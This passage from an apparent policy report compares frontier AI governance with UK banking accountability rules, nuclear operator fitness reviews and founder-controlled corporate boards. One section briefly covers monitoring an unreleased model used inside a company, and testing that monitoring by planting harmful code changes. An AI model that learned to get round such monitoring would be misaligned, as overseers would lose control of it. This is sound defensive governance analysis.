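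Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, found senior people in the industry split on whether rare enforcement means the regime has failed. Some thought the regime was meant to prevent misconduct, and that counting punishments doesn't measure this. But HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) reports that several respondents to an earlier government inquiry feared some managers no longer expected any consequences. A low number of penalties is compatible with both views, so deciding between them requires evidence of how managers behave.

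### Whether managers behave differently

The PRA's 2020 evaluation is encouraging on its face. The PRA surveyed a sample of 140 firms, and 94 percent of the senior managers who answered and 96 percent of the firms said that the regime had changed behavior for the better. About 70 percent of the PRA's own supervisors said that it had helped them hold individuals to account.

The PRA itself advised caution about a survey in which a regulator asks the firms it regulates whether its rules work. Reid adds in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was less than a tenth of the firms concerned. A survey by the trade body UK Finance, described in Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*, also found more caution about risk, but it relied on 60 senior managers at 25 banks to describe themselves and their colleagues.

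Employees are a better source than their bosses on whether senior leaders take responsibility. In an annual survey by the Banking Standards Board, the share of bank staff who agreed that their senior leaders did so, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58 percent in 2016 to 66 percent in 2019. The improvement was modest, and the mix of people in the survey changed as it grew. The PRA did not find that the regime had led firms to cut executives' bonuses more often or by more after something went wrong.

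Firms also reported very little misconduct by their own leaders. They must tell the PRA when they discipline someone for breaking a conduct rule. Across roughly 7,850 senior posts, they sent it 16 such reports about senior managers in about four and a half years, a number the PRA called modest.

Hickman and Brener's interviews suggest that the regime changed both paperwork and attitudes. Some interviewees described more conscientious decisions and clearer records, while others described managers who called in lawyers and avoided risk to protect themselves. A manager at an AI company who delays a release for a month to repeat a doubtful safety test is being usefully cautious, but spending that month collecting legal opinions would cost the company just as much without making anyone safer.

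In an earlier article, Hickman (2023), in *Reforming Bank Culture*, judged the regime sound in principle but falling short in practice.

*Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh, 2023) examines a similar Australian regime for banks through a survey and 41 interviews across 15 organizations. It found that executives felt more accountable and managed risk more diligently. This is useful support from outside the regulator, although it still rests largely on self-reports.

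The claim that personal duties reduce harm rests on testimony so far. No study seems to have compared firms under the regime with similar firms outside it, as researchers have done for American risk committees. Banks joined in March 2016 and about 48,000 smaller financial firms in December 2019, so a researcher could compare changes in the two groups between those dates. Insurers joined fully in December 2018 but make a poor comparison, because a similar regime already covered their senior people. Even the comparison with smaller firms would be rough, because they are very different from banks.

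### What the government is relaxing

In July 2025 the Treasury and both regulators opened consultations on halving the regime's burden. Much of that burden came from the Certification Regime, a companion scheme under which firms must confirm every year that less senior staff are fit for their jobs. It covered about 139,000 people. In 2024–25 the PRA also approved 1,130 senior managers and the FCA approved 5,264.

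The government published its decisions in April 2026. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), it will:

- remove the Certification Regime from statute and let the regulators decide what replaces it;
- let firms fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval;
- repeal the detailed statutory rules on statements of responsibilities, so that regulators can write simpler ones;
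- cut the time limit for approving a senior manager from three months to two.

The government said the reforms were needed mainly because the paperwork was not improving conduct and because Britain's financial industry needed to grow and compete internationally. Firms complained of thousands of repetitive yearly assessments and of having to rewrite statements whenever someone's reporting line changed. But most supporters of the reforms wanted to keep individual accountability. Some defended the statements as an important way to keep responsibilities clear, and a minority wanted regulators to keep approving appointments, because a firm's parent company might otherwise push through an unsuitable candidate.

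On October 22, 2026, the regulators proposed detailed changes. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports the FCA's estimate that the changes would save firms £229.9 million a year, about 53 percent of the cost of complying. The FCA admitted that under the changes it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* similarly warned about appointments without approval. Managers appointed this way would still be under the duty of responsibility. The changes need new legislation, and UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) shows that the bill was still in the House of Commons on November 27.

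This episode complicates the competition argument. A British law binds every bank in Britain but not their competitors in New York, and the government is loosening the regime partly because financial centers compete. A governance requirement for AI would face the same pressure if only one country adopted it. Still, the central duty has survived ten years of that pressure. Firms may support it because it helps them run their business, or because it so rarely burdens them.

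### A map of responsibilities for an AI developer

Little in the regime is specific to finance. *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026) recommends that organizations in other industries name a senior person to answer for cyber security, and cites the regime as a proven precedent. The European code for AI models also calls for developers to assign responsibility for risk. The table shows how a British-style map might divide responsibility for three decisions at a frontier developer.

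| Decision | Who answers for it | What that person must secure | What a regulator could inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Chief executive | Complete safety tests, an answer to every serious objection, and a way to withdraw the model | Dated test results, written objections, signed reasons for release |
| Using an unreleased model inside the company | Head of research | Limits on what the model may do, monitoring of what it does, and a working way to stop it | List of permitted uses, activity logs, trials of the monitoring |
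| Protecting model weights | Head of security | Few people with access, quick repair of weaknesses, and honest reports of what the company cannot defend against | Access records, results of staged break-ins, overdue repairs |

The second column omits the chief risk officer because the person who challenges a decision should not also be responsible for it. The chief risk officer's statement would cover the quality of the risk assessment and whether it reached the board. If the assessment was wrong because someone hid a test result, the chief risk officer might be at fault for not finding that result. The chief executive would have to explain why the model was released if the assessment was right and they released it anyway.

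Internal use is the easiest of the three to leave unassigned. A release has a date and usually a meeting, whereas researchers may start using a new model for one small task and gradually give it more. The statement should specify when responsibility begins, for example when anyone outside the team that trained the model first uses it. Otherwise, a head of research could deny responsibility because testing had not finished, and a head of product could do so because the model was not yet a product.

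Naming an executive as the owner of a standard also makes it harder to narrow that standard without anyone defending the change. When Anthropic decided in May 2025 that its third safety level did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, it gave its reasons as a company. Under this map, the head of security would have to give those reasons personally, and a regulator could ask what that person had done to check them.

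The danger is that the company picks a scapegoat. A chief executive who wanted a release could put a subordinate's name on the decision. A statute that makes the chief executive responsible for the release prevents the simplest version of this. The PRA also held Hunter, as chief executive, to a standard it called "more exacting" than his colleagues', according to Macfarlanes' *Second fine by PRA for breach of Senior Manager Conduct Rules*. For the other two posts, the law would have to give the named person the authority to refuse, and it is harder to ensure that this authority is real in a company its founder controls.

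Naming one person may also not be enough. A&O Shearman's *Former chief executive of bank fined for failing to take reasonable steps* concludes from Hunter's case that one manager alone will seldom be responsible for failures of a firm's systems. If a thief steals a model's weights through a tool that the research team had insisted on using, the heads of security and research may both have failed. A responsibilities map should allow for shared duties, provided that it states each person's part.

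Fears that the personal risk would deter good candidates were mostly exaggerated in British banking. Hickman and Brener found little effect on recruitment and no support for reports that candidates demanded "danger money", and most firms told the PRA that they could still hire the people they needed. But some people consulted by the PRA reported difficulty recruiting from information technology and digital services, partly because such people were in demand everywhere, and several firms told the Treasury that the regime put off candidates from the United States. Frontier AI developers hire their leaders from these same groups, so recruitment may be a bigger problem for them. A rule covering every developer would at least stop candidates from avoiding the duty by joining a rival.

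### Reasonable steps when experts disagree

The reasonable steps test works best when competent people in a field know roughly what to do. An experienced technology executive knows to check whether a supplier is ready before moving millions of bank accounts. Frontier AI has fewer settled practices.

Suppose one team estimates a 1 percent chance that a new model would help someone carry out an attack causing £1 billion of harm, and another team estimates 10 percent. A month of laboratory work would show whether the model is dangerous and, if so, lead to a fix, but the delay would cost £30 million. Waiting would avoid £10 million of expected harm on the first estimate, which does not justify the cost, and £100 million on the second, which clearly does. If both teams are competent, a tribunal could not call either team's choice unreasonable from the figures alone.

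It could still examine how the chief executive made the choice. Someone who never asked for the second estimate, or who rejected it without recording a reason, has failed in much the way that Abarca did. A chief executive who told the regulator about only the lower figure would also fail the test. Where experts disagree, though, the duty mainly prevents willful ignorance and concealment. A chief executive who heard both teams, wrote a careful memo and still released the model recklessly would probably escape punishment.

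The legal test takes account of what a manager knew, so it could discourage safety testing in the same way as a duty to act on the results. Abarca's fine shows that failing to ask can itself be a breach, but a regulator can prove such a breach more easily if the law already specifies which tests a developer must run.

Competition could also lower the standard. If every developer skipped the month of laboratory work, an executive could argue that a reasonable person in that job would skip it too. A tribunal might reject the argument, but it would need confidence to declare a whole industry unreasonable. The regulator can avoid this by publishing minimum steps in advance, such as having a second team repeat any test on which the case for release depends. It would then have to update the list as testing methods changed.

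For weight security, the test has to allow for attacks that no company can stop. RAND thinks that protection against the most capable states is not yet possible, so a theft by one of them would not prove that the head of security had been careless. Leaving a known weakness open for six months might prove carelessness, as might telling the board that the weights were safe from such an attacker.

British regulators have already encountered a further difficulty at banks that use autonomous AI. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) summarizes the Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance published that July. The review found that managers may struggle to show they took reasonable steps when an AI system acts within set limits and people monitor it without clear evidence that they control it. It called for more guidance from the regulator on what "reasonable steps" means in such cases. No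 respondent argued for changing the accountability model.

A head of research whose unreleased model writes thousands of lines of code a day would be in the same position, because no person could read them all. But that executive could test the monitoring by having the company secretly plant 20 harmful changes in the code. If reviewers caught 19, the head of research would have some evidence of control. If they caught only 8, it would be hard to defend as reasonable a decision to keep giving the model the same freedom, whatever experts thought about the model itself.

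## Fitness tests for companies that hold nuclear licenses

Nuclear regulators judge whether a whole company is fit to run a reactor before they let it do so, much as British financial regulators judge whether an executive is fit for a senior post. They can reassess the company when something goes wrong. In the United States and Japan, they have kept undamaged reactors shut for years partly because they doubted the people in charge.

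### Companies, owners and workers

Nuclear law applies separate tests to the company, its owners and its workers. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, consider a company's technical and financial qualifications and its character. A technically qualified company has enough trained people and a suitable organization to run the plant. To qualify financially for an operating license, a company must normally estimate the plant's running costs for the first five years and show where the money will come from. The NRC exempts electric utilities from this step because state regulators let them charge customers enough to recover reasonable costs.

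A new owner could undermine these tests, so the NRC must consent in writing before a license changes hands, even if the buyer acquires only the parent company. The NRC also checks whether the new license holder is qualified.

The test for owners mainly concerns nationality. For decades the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could not license a reactor owned, controlled or dominated by foreigners. According to Mondaq, this ban ended a plan for new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland after the American partner withdrew, leaving only the French company EDF. Congress relaxed the ban in 2024. Under the NRC's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026), owners from 37 countries may now hold a reactor license if the NRC finds no threat to national security or public safety. The rule took effect on July 7, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

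The ban still applies to owners from other countries, but governance can sometimes help them qualify. The law firm Pillsbury describes draft NRC guidance, never adopted, under which even a majority foreign owner might be acceptable if the company's structure cancelled out the owner's control. For example, a company could reserve decisions about nuclear safety for directors who are American citizens. The regulator would be using a governance check to restrain an owner it did not trust.

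Part 26 of the NRC's regulations covers whether workers are fit to work on a given day. It has long required random drug and alcohol tests, training for supervisors in spotting impaired staff, and limits on working hours, such as no more than 16 hours in any 24 for people in key jobs. A sober, well-rested operator may still work for a badly run company, so passing is weak evidence of good governance.

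All these details may change, because the NRC is reexamining its requirements under an executive order of May 2025.

In Britain, a standard condition of every nuclear site license requires the operator to keep enough money and staff to run the site safely. Before it reorganizes or cuts staff, the operator must assess how the change could affect safety, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation can require its agreement before a major change goes ahead. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that an AI developer might quietly abolish an internal safeguard. A similar license condition would make the developer justify that decision before carrying it out.

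### Three Mile Island Unit 1

On March 28, 1979, much of the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted in the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant. The plant's other reactor, Unit 1, was undamaged and already shut for refueling. The NRC ordered it to stay shut until public hearings had established whether its operator, Metropolitan Edison, could run it safely.

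In March 1980 the NRC gave the hearing board, made up of a lawyer and two scientists, a list of questions about the company's management. The board had to examine whether the company had enough staff and money, whether its chain of command suited a nuclear plant, and whether qualified people were reviewing safety. It also had to find out what the NRC's inspectors thought of the managers, and how the company's rule violations and reported malfunctions compared with the rest of the industry's.

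The NRC expected 60 days of hearings, but they took 155 days and produced a record of more than 100,000 pages, according to the federal appeals court's opinion in *In Re Three Mile Island Alert, Inc* (Stapleton, 1985).

The board first ruled in the company's favor in August 1981, but soon had to reopen the question because operators had cheated on their licensing exams. A criminal investigation also found that staff at Unit 2 had falsified tests for leaks in the reactor's cooling system before the accident. The board had known about the investigation in 1981 but lacked the information to consider it. In February 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one charge and did not contest six others. The NRC's staff concluded that year that they would probably have found the company unfit in the original hearings if they had known about its conduct.

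The Nuclear Regulatory Commission found integrity harder to define than competence. In its *Memorandum and Order* (1985), the commissioners judged integrity by the company's candor, truthfulness, willingness to follow the rules and acceptance of responsibility for public safety. They considered only conduct with a rational connection to running a reactor, and they looked at the whole pattern of that conduct, including how the company had corrected its mistakes.

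By then the company had changed a great deal:

- In January 1982 a new company in the same group, GPU Nuclear, replaced Metropolitan Edison as the operator. It had no business except running the group's nuclear plants.
- Of its 12 senior officers, 8 had joined the group after the accident.
- About 915 employees worked on Unit 1, up from 315, and the training staff had grown from 7 to 55.
- Three outside directors had joined its board and formed a safety committee. The committee had its own staff to monitor the plants, and sent its reports to the NRC and the public.

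The company had offered to create the safety committee in November 1983, while waiting for the NRC's decision. In February 1985 the NRC ordered it to keep both the committee and the enlarged board unless the NRC agreed otherwise. The NRC also barred most of the people who had operated Unit 2 before the accident from holding responsible jobs at Unit 1 unless it approved.

The NRC allowed Unit 1 to restart in May 1985, after its staff certified that the company had met 155 conditions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Decision to restart reactor at Three Mile Island is symbolic win* (1985) reported that Pennsylvania's governor and both its senators had wanted more hearings on the company's competence first. The commissioners replied that they were judging the company's current managers, and that those managers had taken no part in the earlier misconduct. The appeals court upheld the decision.

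The case shows that a regulator can examine a company's management in detail and make it change. It is weaker evidence that the changes made the reactor safer. Unit 1 ran until 2019 without a serious accident, but American reactors in general also avoided serious accidents in that period, and no one can know how Unit 1 would have performed without its safety committee. The hearings also show that a fitness test depends heavily on honest information. A former operator's allegations and a criminal investigation did more to expose Metropolitan Edison's falsified records than years of questions about management.

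### TEPCO and the ban on moving fuel

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where three reactors melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. In 2013 it applied to restart two undamaged reactors at another plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority separately reviewed whether TEPCO was fit to run them, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body.

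That review relied heavily on what TEPCO's managers told the regulator. After meeting them in August 2017, the regulator reported that they had shown sincerity, determination and a commitment to put safety first. It also asked for more than a promise, and TEPCO agreed to write its safety pledge into the plant's legally binding safety program (The Japan Times, 2017). In December the regulator concluded that it had no reason to find TEPCO technically incapable. About half of some 800 public comments on the assessment had questioned the company's qualification (The Japan Times, 2017).

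Less than three years later, a control-room operator at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa could not find his identity card and took a colleague's from a locker. TEPCO's *Summary of the Improvement Action Report on Unauthorized ID Card Use* (2021) recounts how he lied at several checkpoints, had his biometric data registered again under the colleague's name, and entered the main control room. Guards noticed that he did not look like the photograph but let him through. Some guards, who worked for a contractor, said it was hard to object because TEPCO employees had complained about them in the past.

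The regulator then found that intruder detection equipment had failed in 15 places at the plant. The backup measures were inadequate in 10 of them (The Japan Times, 2021).

TEPCO's account of how this happened shows how a safeguard can gradually weaken. To save money, the plant cut spending on leased security equipment from about 1.34 billion yen in the 2015 financial year to about 130 million in 2020. It also scaled back its maintenance contract, and the contractor cut its team at the plant from six people to three. The contractor had warned head office that quality might suffer, but head office told it to talk to the plant. The plant believed it could manage by reviewing its own procedures, but investigators found no evidence that it did. Staff also reported each failure to the regulator and took the lack of any particular response to mean that nothing was wrong.

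Britain's license condition is meant to catch decisions like these by requiring the operator to study the likely effect of a cut before making it.

In March 2021 the Nuclear Regulation Authority gave the plant's security its worst rating. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the commissioners discussed revoking TEPCO's license for the plant or halting operations for up to a year. On April 14 the regulator instead prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant until the company's improvements had clearly worked, which prevented it from loading fuel into the reactors and running them.

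To get the ban lifted, TEPCO had to explain the failures and show that it had dealt with their causes. An outside review committee interviewed 29 people, including the president, and surveyed about 4,000 employees. The company set up an office directly under the president to monitor behavior around plant security. It also revised the pledge in its safety program. According to JAIF, the new version made the president responsible for monitoring the conduct of employees and contractors and acting promptly if it deteriorated.

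The regulator spent 4,268 person-hours on extra inspections, according to JAIF. On December 27, 2023, it lifted the ban and again found TEPCO eligible to operate reactors. The regulator's chairman said that the company was "only at the starting line."

Problems continued under the new arrangements. Bloomberg's *Japan's watchdog flags document mishandling at TEPCO nuclear plant* (2025) described another security breach at the plant, in which an employee mishandled confidential documents. TEPCO restarted a reactor there in 2026, the 15th restarted in Japan since the 2011 disaster, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

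The 2017 review had asked managers about their attitudes while the plant's security was already getting worse. The inspections of 2021 to 2023 were a better test because inspectors could see whether guards challenged people and how quickly technicians repaired equipment. Inspectors can still be deceived. In September 2026 the president and chair of another Japanese utility, Chubu Electric, announced their resignations after the company manipulated earthquake safety data for two reactors over several years. AsiaOne's *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) adds that Chubu would withdraw its applications to restart the reactors.

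TEPCO's experience also complicates the competition argument, because it shows that financial pressure can weaken a safeguard without a race. The same security rules applied to every Japanese operator, and TEPCO was not trying to overtake a rival. In its report, TEPCO attributed the aging equipment partly to its poor finances after Fukushima. Applying a rule to every company does not prevent this if nobody checks whether the safeguard still works.

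### American reactors in competitive markets

Most American reactors once belonged to utilities that sold power at prices set by regulators. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at reactors they kept. The NRC's safety rules applied to both groups, but the sold reactors had new owners and earned the market price for their power. Researchers later used the same method, difference-in-differences, to study bank risk committees.

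A serious nuclear accident is too rare to study statistically, so Hausman used more common warning signs. A summary on the LSE (2014) website lists them as unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the NRC, and workers' exposure to radiation. All fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, while the sold reactors generated more electricity. The estimates were imprecise because even these events are uncommon, but the direction of the effects was the same in several versions of the analysis.

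*Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (Hausman, 2014) offers the explanation that managers in a competitive market have a strong interest in avoiding incidents. A plant earns nothing while it is shut. At a price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses 1,000 × 24 × $40 = $960,000 in sales each day it is out of service. A regulated utility could often recover much of this loss from its customers, while an independent producer has to bear it.

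Later researchers disputed the size of the improvement. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected what its authors saw as problems with the data and methods in this line of research. The effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. So the sales may not have made reactors safer, but neither study reports that safety got worse.

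This is some of the best available evidence on whether competition erodes safety when the same rules bind everyone, and it suggests that competition need not erode it. It cannot show that the rules were the reason, because no reactors faced competition without NRC oversight. Some buyers also specialized in running reactors, so better management may have offset any harm from competition.

The warning signs also cannot rule out a higher risk of disaster. Suppose 100 reactors each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year. Over ten years, the expected number of accidents is 100 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.1. If competition doubled the risk, the expected number would be 0.2, and the most likely outcome would still be no accidents.

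### Operators that inspect one another

American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island, though no statute required them to. They feared that another accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every plant, so each company had a reason to care how the others ran their plants.

About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced people from other operators. They watch employees at work, compare the plant with the industry's best practice, and grade it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers', which can be embarrassing, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. INPO keeps its reports confidential. This makes it easier for staff to speak openly, but outsiders cannot easily judge how demanding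 the inspectors are.

The history of Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows the limits of this arrangement. INPO criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner's directors a very critical letter, and the company's president and chairman both left early in 1988. The owner made major changes only when the NRC had closed the plant and would not let it reopen.

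INPO has lasted more than four decades without a law requiring it, which counts against the strict claim that only law can preserve a check. But the NRC has always backed that check, which gives operators a reason to take INPO's expert advice. The NRC accepts INPO's accreditation of training programs as a way to meet federal requirements, so a company that left INPO would have to satisfy the NRC another way. The NRC also considered outside evaluations of GPU Nuclear, including one by INPO, when it was deciding whether to let Unit 1 restart.

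Frontier developers would find it harder to copy this arrangement. A nuclear plant loses no customers when an engineer from another plant learns how it trains its staff, but an engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn how to build a better model. Even METR, which does not compete with Anthropic, had to accept redactions meant to keep such details from other developers. An AI version of INPO would probably need its own permanent inspectors and so lose some of the expertise that INPO gets by borrowing staff.

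### Where reactors and AI developers differ

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, consider civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the four industries they examine, because an accident in either could cause more harm than the industry could pay for. They acknowledge that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that both technologies need huge, visible and expensive facilities, so a regulator can concentrate on a few companies. Belfield notes that this argument would weaken if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for the largest facilities.

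The two industries are similar in the size of the danger and the number of companies, but they differ greatly in how much a company gains by dropping a check, which is what the competition argument depends on. In the example of the two labs, a lab that dropped its check gained 12 (10 from its rival and 2 in saved costs), against an expected loss of 8.

A regulated utility would have gained almost nothing by dropping the check. Its customers paid for the check through their bills, so removing it saved the company little, and a utility with a regional monopoly had no rivals to take customers from. An independent producer keeps the 2 it saves, but it takes little business from other plants, because a reactor normally runs close to full power and cannot produce much more by skipping the check. The producer would gain 2 and expect to lose 8, so it keeps the check.

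On these figures, the gain for the reactors in Hausman's study rose from about 0 to about 2, while an AI developer in a close race faces a gain of 12. The study is good evidence that ordinary pressure to cut costs need not make a regulated industry less safe, but it is much weaker evidence about companies that could lose their whole position by moving slowly.

A rule covering every frontier developer would narrow this gap a little. If they all had to pay for the same checks, they could all raise their prices to cover the cost, much as utilities do. But developers would still gain from being first, so each would want its own checks to take as little time as possible.

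The speed of change also affects what a regulator can learn about a company. Reactor designs last for decades, so the board at Three Mile Island could compare the operator's violations and malfunctions with those of other plants, and the NRC could test operators on procedures that would still apply the following year. Frontier developers release new models every few months and keep changing how they train them, so a good record with last year's model is weaker evidence that a developer can manage the next one. There are also too few developers to establish what a normal record looks like.

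Some of the NRC's questions would also apply to AI developers, because the answers do not depend on the design of the machine. A regulator could ask whether a developer has enough people reviewing safety, whether they have the standing to object, and whether managers have told the truth about earlier failures. It would have to ask more often than nuclear regulators do, since a developer can reorganize its safety team between models. The cases of Metropolitan Edison and TEPCO also suggest checking the answers against records, inspections and the accounts of junior staff, because senior managers at both companies were unreliable sources on what was happening inside their plants.

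## Required checks in a company its founder controls

After the accident at Three Mile Island, a new company with mostly new officers took over the undamaged reactor before the NRC let it restart. A regulator could not count on such a change at a company whose founder has enough votes to choose and remove the directors. That founder can stay in charge indefinitely and replace anyone whose job is to object. If a law required a board risk committee and a chief risk officer, the founder could appoint loyal friends to both and still comply.

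### What it takes to refuse a founder

Whether a required officer or committee can refuse a founder depends on who appoints and removes them, what they know, whether they can stop a decision, and what happens to them afterward.

The power to appoint and dismiss matters most, because a founder who can dismiss the person holding a veto can quickly undo the veto. Suppose the law required the founder to give a regulator 60 days' notice, with reasons, before removing the chief risk officer. That officer's veto would then last at least 60 days, a long delay for a company that releases a model every few months. The regulator would also have time to find out what the disagreement was about.

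An objector also needs information the founder has not filtered. If a committee sees only a summary written by the team that wants to ship the model, it will rarely find a reason to object. It needs the original test results and the right to question the people who ran the tests.

Regulations more often give a required body the power to advise than the power to stop a decision. The risk committees that American banks must have, for example, cannot stop one. An adviser can still persuade a founder or make it embarrassing to go ahead, but a founder with a majority of the votes has less reason than most chief executives to fear embarrassment.

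Finally, a person must be able to refuse without risking a large financial loss. A chief risk officer who would lose $20 million in unvested shares if dismissed puts that sum at risk with each objection. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares the protection the officer needs to the cord on a Toyota assembly line, which any worker may pull to stop the factory without being punished. A law could let the officer keep the shares after an unfair dismissal, or it could require the company to pay the officer in cash, so that a profitable release would not make the officer richer.

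### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, but could not make the dismissal last. On paper, few boards were better placed to oppose a founder. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time. The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and Altman had no block of votes to remove them.

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave the public almost no details. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Within five days the company agreed to take Altman back, and three of the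 four directors who voted against him lost their seats.

The board had the right powers of appointment and dismissal, but it was poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The directors had also done little to protect their decision. They had not won over the staff or the main investor, and they had no successor the staff would accept.

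The directors may also have been wrong to remove Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for OpenAI's next board, concluded in 2024 that they had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also criticized them for acting hastily, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. But even with an excellent reason to remove him, the board would have faced the same threat of mass resignation.

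A rule binding every developer might have helped a little, though no law could have made 700 people keep working for a board they did not trust. If AI developers had needed a regulator's approval to appoint a chief executive, as British banks do, Microsoft could not have put Altman in charge of a new frontier lab over a weekend. The directors could also have shown the regulator their evidence in confidence, and the regulator could have told the staff whether the concern was serious.

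Dismissing the chief executive is also the most drastic check a board has. Employees who would resign over losing a popular leader might accept a three-month delay to one model. If a governance requirement gave a committee power over particular releases, staff would have less to accept, and the committee's decisions might stand even though the dismissal did not.

### What stock exchanges excuse

If their boards removed them, the founders of Meta and SpaceX could use their own votes to get their jobs back, whereas Altman had to rely on OpenAI's staff and Microsoft.

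American stock exchanges impose governance requirements on the companies they list, but they excuse a controlled company from many of them. On Nasdaq, a company is controlled if one person or group has more than half of the votes for directors. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the June 2026 prospectus for its share sale, a controlled company may do without:

- a board with a majority of independent directors;
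- a committee of independent directors to choose or recommend candidates for the board;
- a committee of independent directors to set executives' pay;
- yearly reviews of how those two committees performed.

The exemption rests on the view that a majority owner is entitled to run the company, and that investors who dislike this need not buy the shares. But people outside the company, who would bear much of the harm from an AI accident, never agreed to the arrangement by buying shares. Few companies go as far as the exemption permits. Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found insiders held a majority on only 3 to 4 percent of boards in a broad index of American companies.

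Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has about 61 percent of its votes, according to a shareholder proposal reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Even so, Meta has chosen a mostly independent board. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists every board candidate except Zuckerberg as independent. Meta also has a risk and strategy committee of only independent directors. Its listed duties are to review strategy, recommend how to balance growth against risk, and oversee how managers carry out policies, none of which lets it stop a product. The committee was formed in June 2025 and met twice that year.

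SpaceX became a frontier developer in February 2026, when it bought Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Musk has about 82 percent of the votes. One class of shares, most of which he owns, carries ten votes per share. Its holders alone elect 51 percent of the directors, and only they can remove him as chief executive, as chairman or from the board. According to Fortune (2026), the overseers of several pension funds wrote to the company that, "as a mathematical matter," Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself. Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control* points out that at most companies with two classes of shares, the board still has the formal power to dismiss the chief executive.

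SpaceX's other shareholders can do little through the courts. To sue a director on the company's behalf, they need 3 percent of its shares, a stake SpaceX valued at about $53 billion. They must also prove fraud, intentional misconduct or something similar, so a director who neglected a serious risk would probably not be liable. CII (2026), an association of large investors, also objected that the extra votes never expire. A merger with Tesla could change these arrangements, but the two companies had not settled terms by December 4, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

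A controlling founder can be good for safety. Investors who want faster releases cannot remove the founder, so a founder who cares about safety can accept losses that would get another chief executive fired. Anthropic's founders have protected its trust from shareholders in this way. But the benefit depends on one person, or a few, continuing to care about safety.

### The audit committee that no founder can avoid

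Controlled companies must still have an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires this of nearly every listed American company. The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside accountants who check the company's books, and its members may not take consulting fees from the company. SpaceX must have such a committee even though Musk can choose everyone on it.

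A director can count as formally independent and still have ties to the founder who controls the company. Peggy Alford was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy founded by Zuckerberg and his wife, from 2017 to 2019, and joined Meta's board in 2019. Meta counts her as independent. She chairs the committee that sets Zuckerberg's pay and recommends directors, and was due to join the audit committee in May 2026. She may well be an excellent and stubborn director, but a test based mainly on business ties to the company reveals little about a director's loyalty to the person who controls it.

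The votes at Meta's annual meeting that month show how much the founder's support matters. Based on the share counts published by Meta (2026) and in *Meta AGM Results*, Zuckerberg had about 3.42 billion of the 5.18 billion votes present, or 66 percent. John Elkann won a board seat with 82.7 percent. If Zuckerberg supported him, about half or more of the other votes went against him. A proposal to end the unequal voting rights failed with 26.5 percent. If Zuckerberg opposed it, more than three-quarters of the other votes were in favor.

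An audit committee in a company its founder controls gets its power mostly from outside the boardroom. A listed company needs an accounting firm's opinion on its yearly accounts, and the firm can refuse to give a clean one. Executives who certify false accounts can go to prison. If the founder replaces a difficult committee member, the new member must also be independent and will deal with the same accountants. If a director resigns in protest, the company must disclose the disagreement. An AI risk committee would have none of this support unless the law provided it, for example by requiring an outside evaluator's signed opinion before a release.

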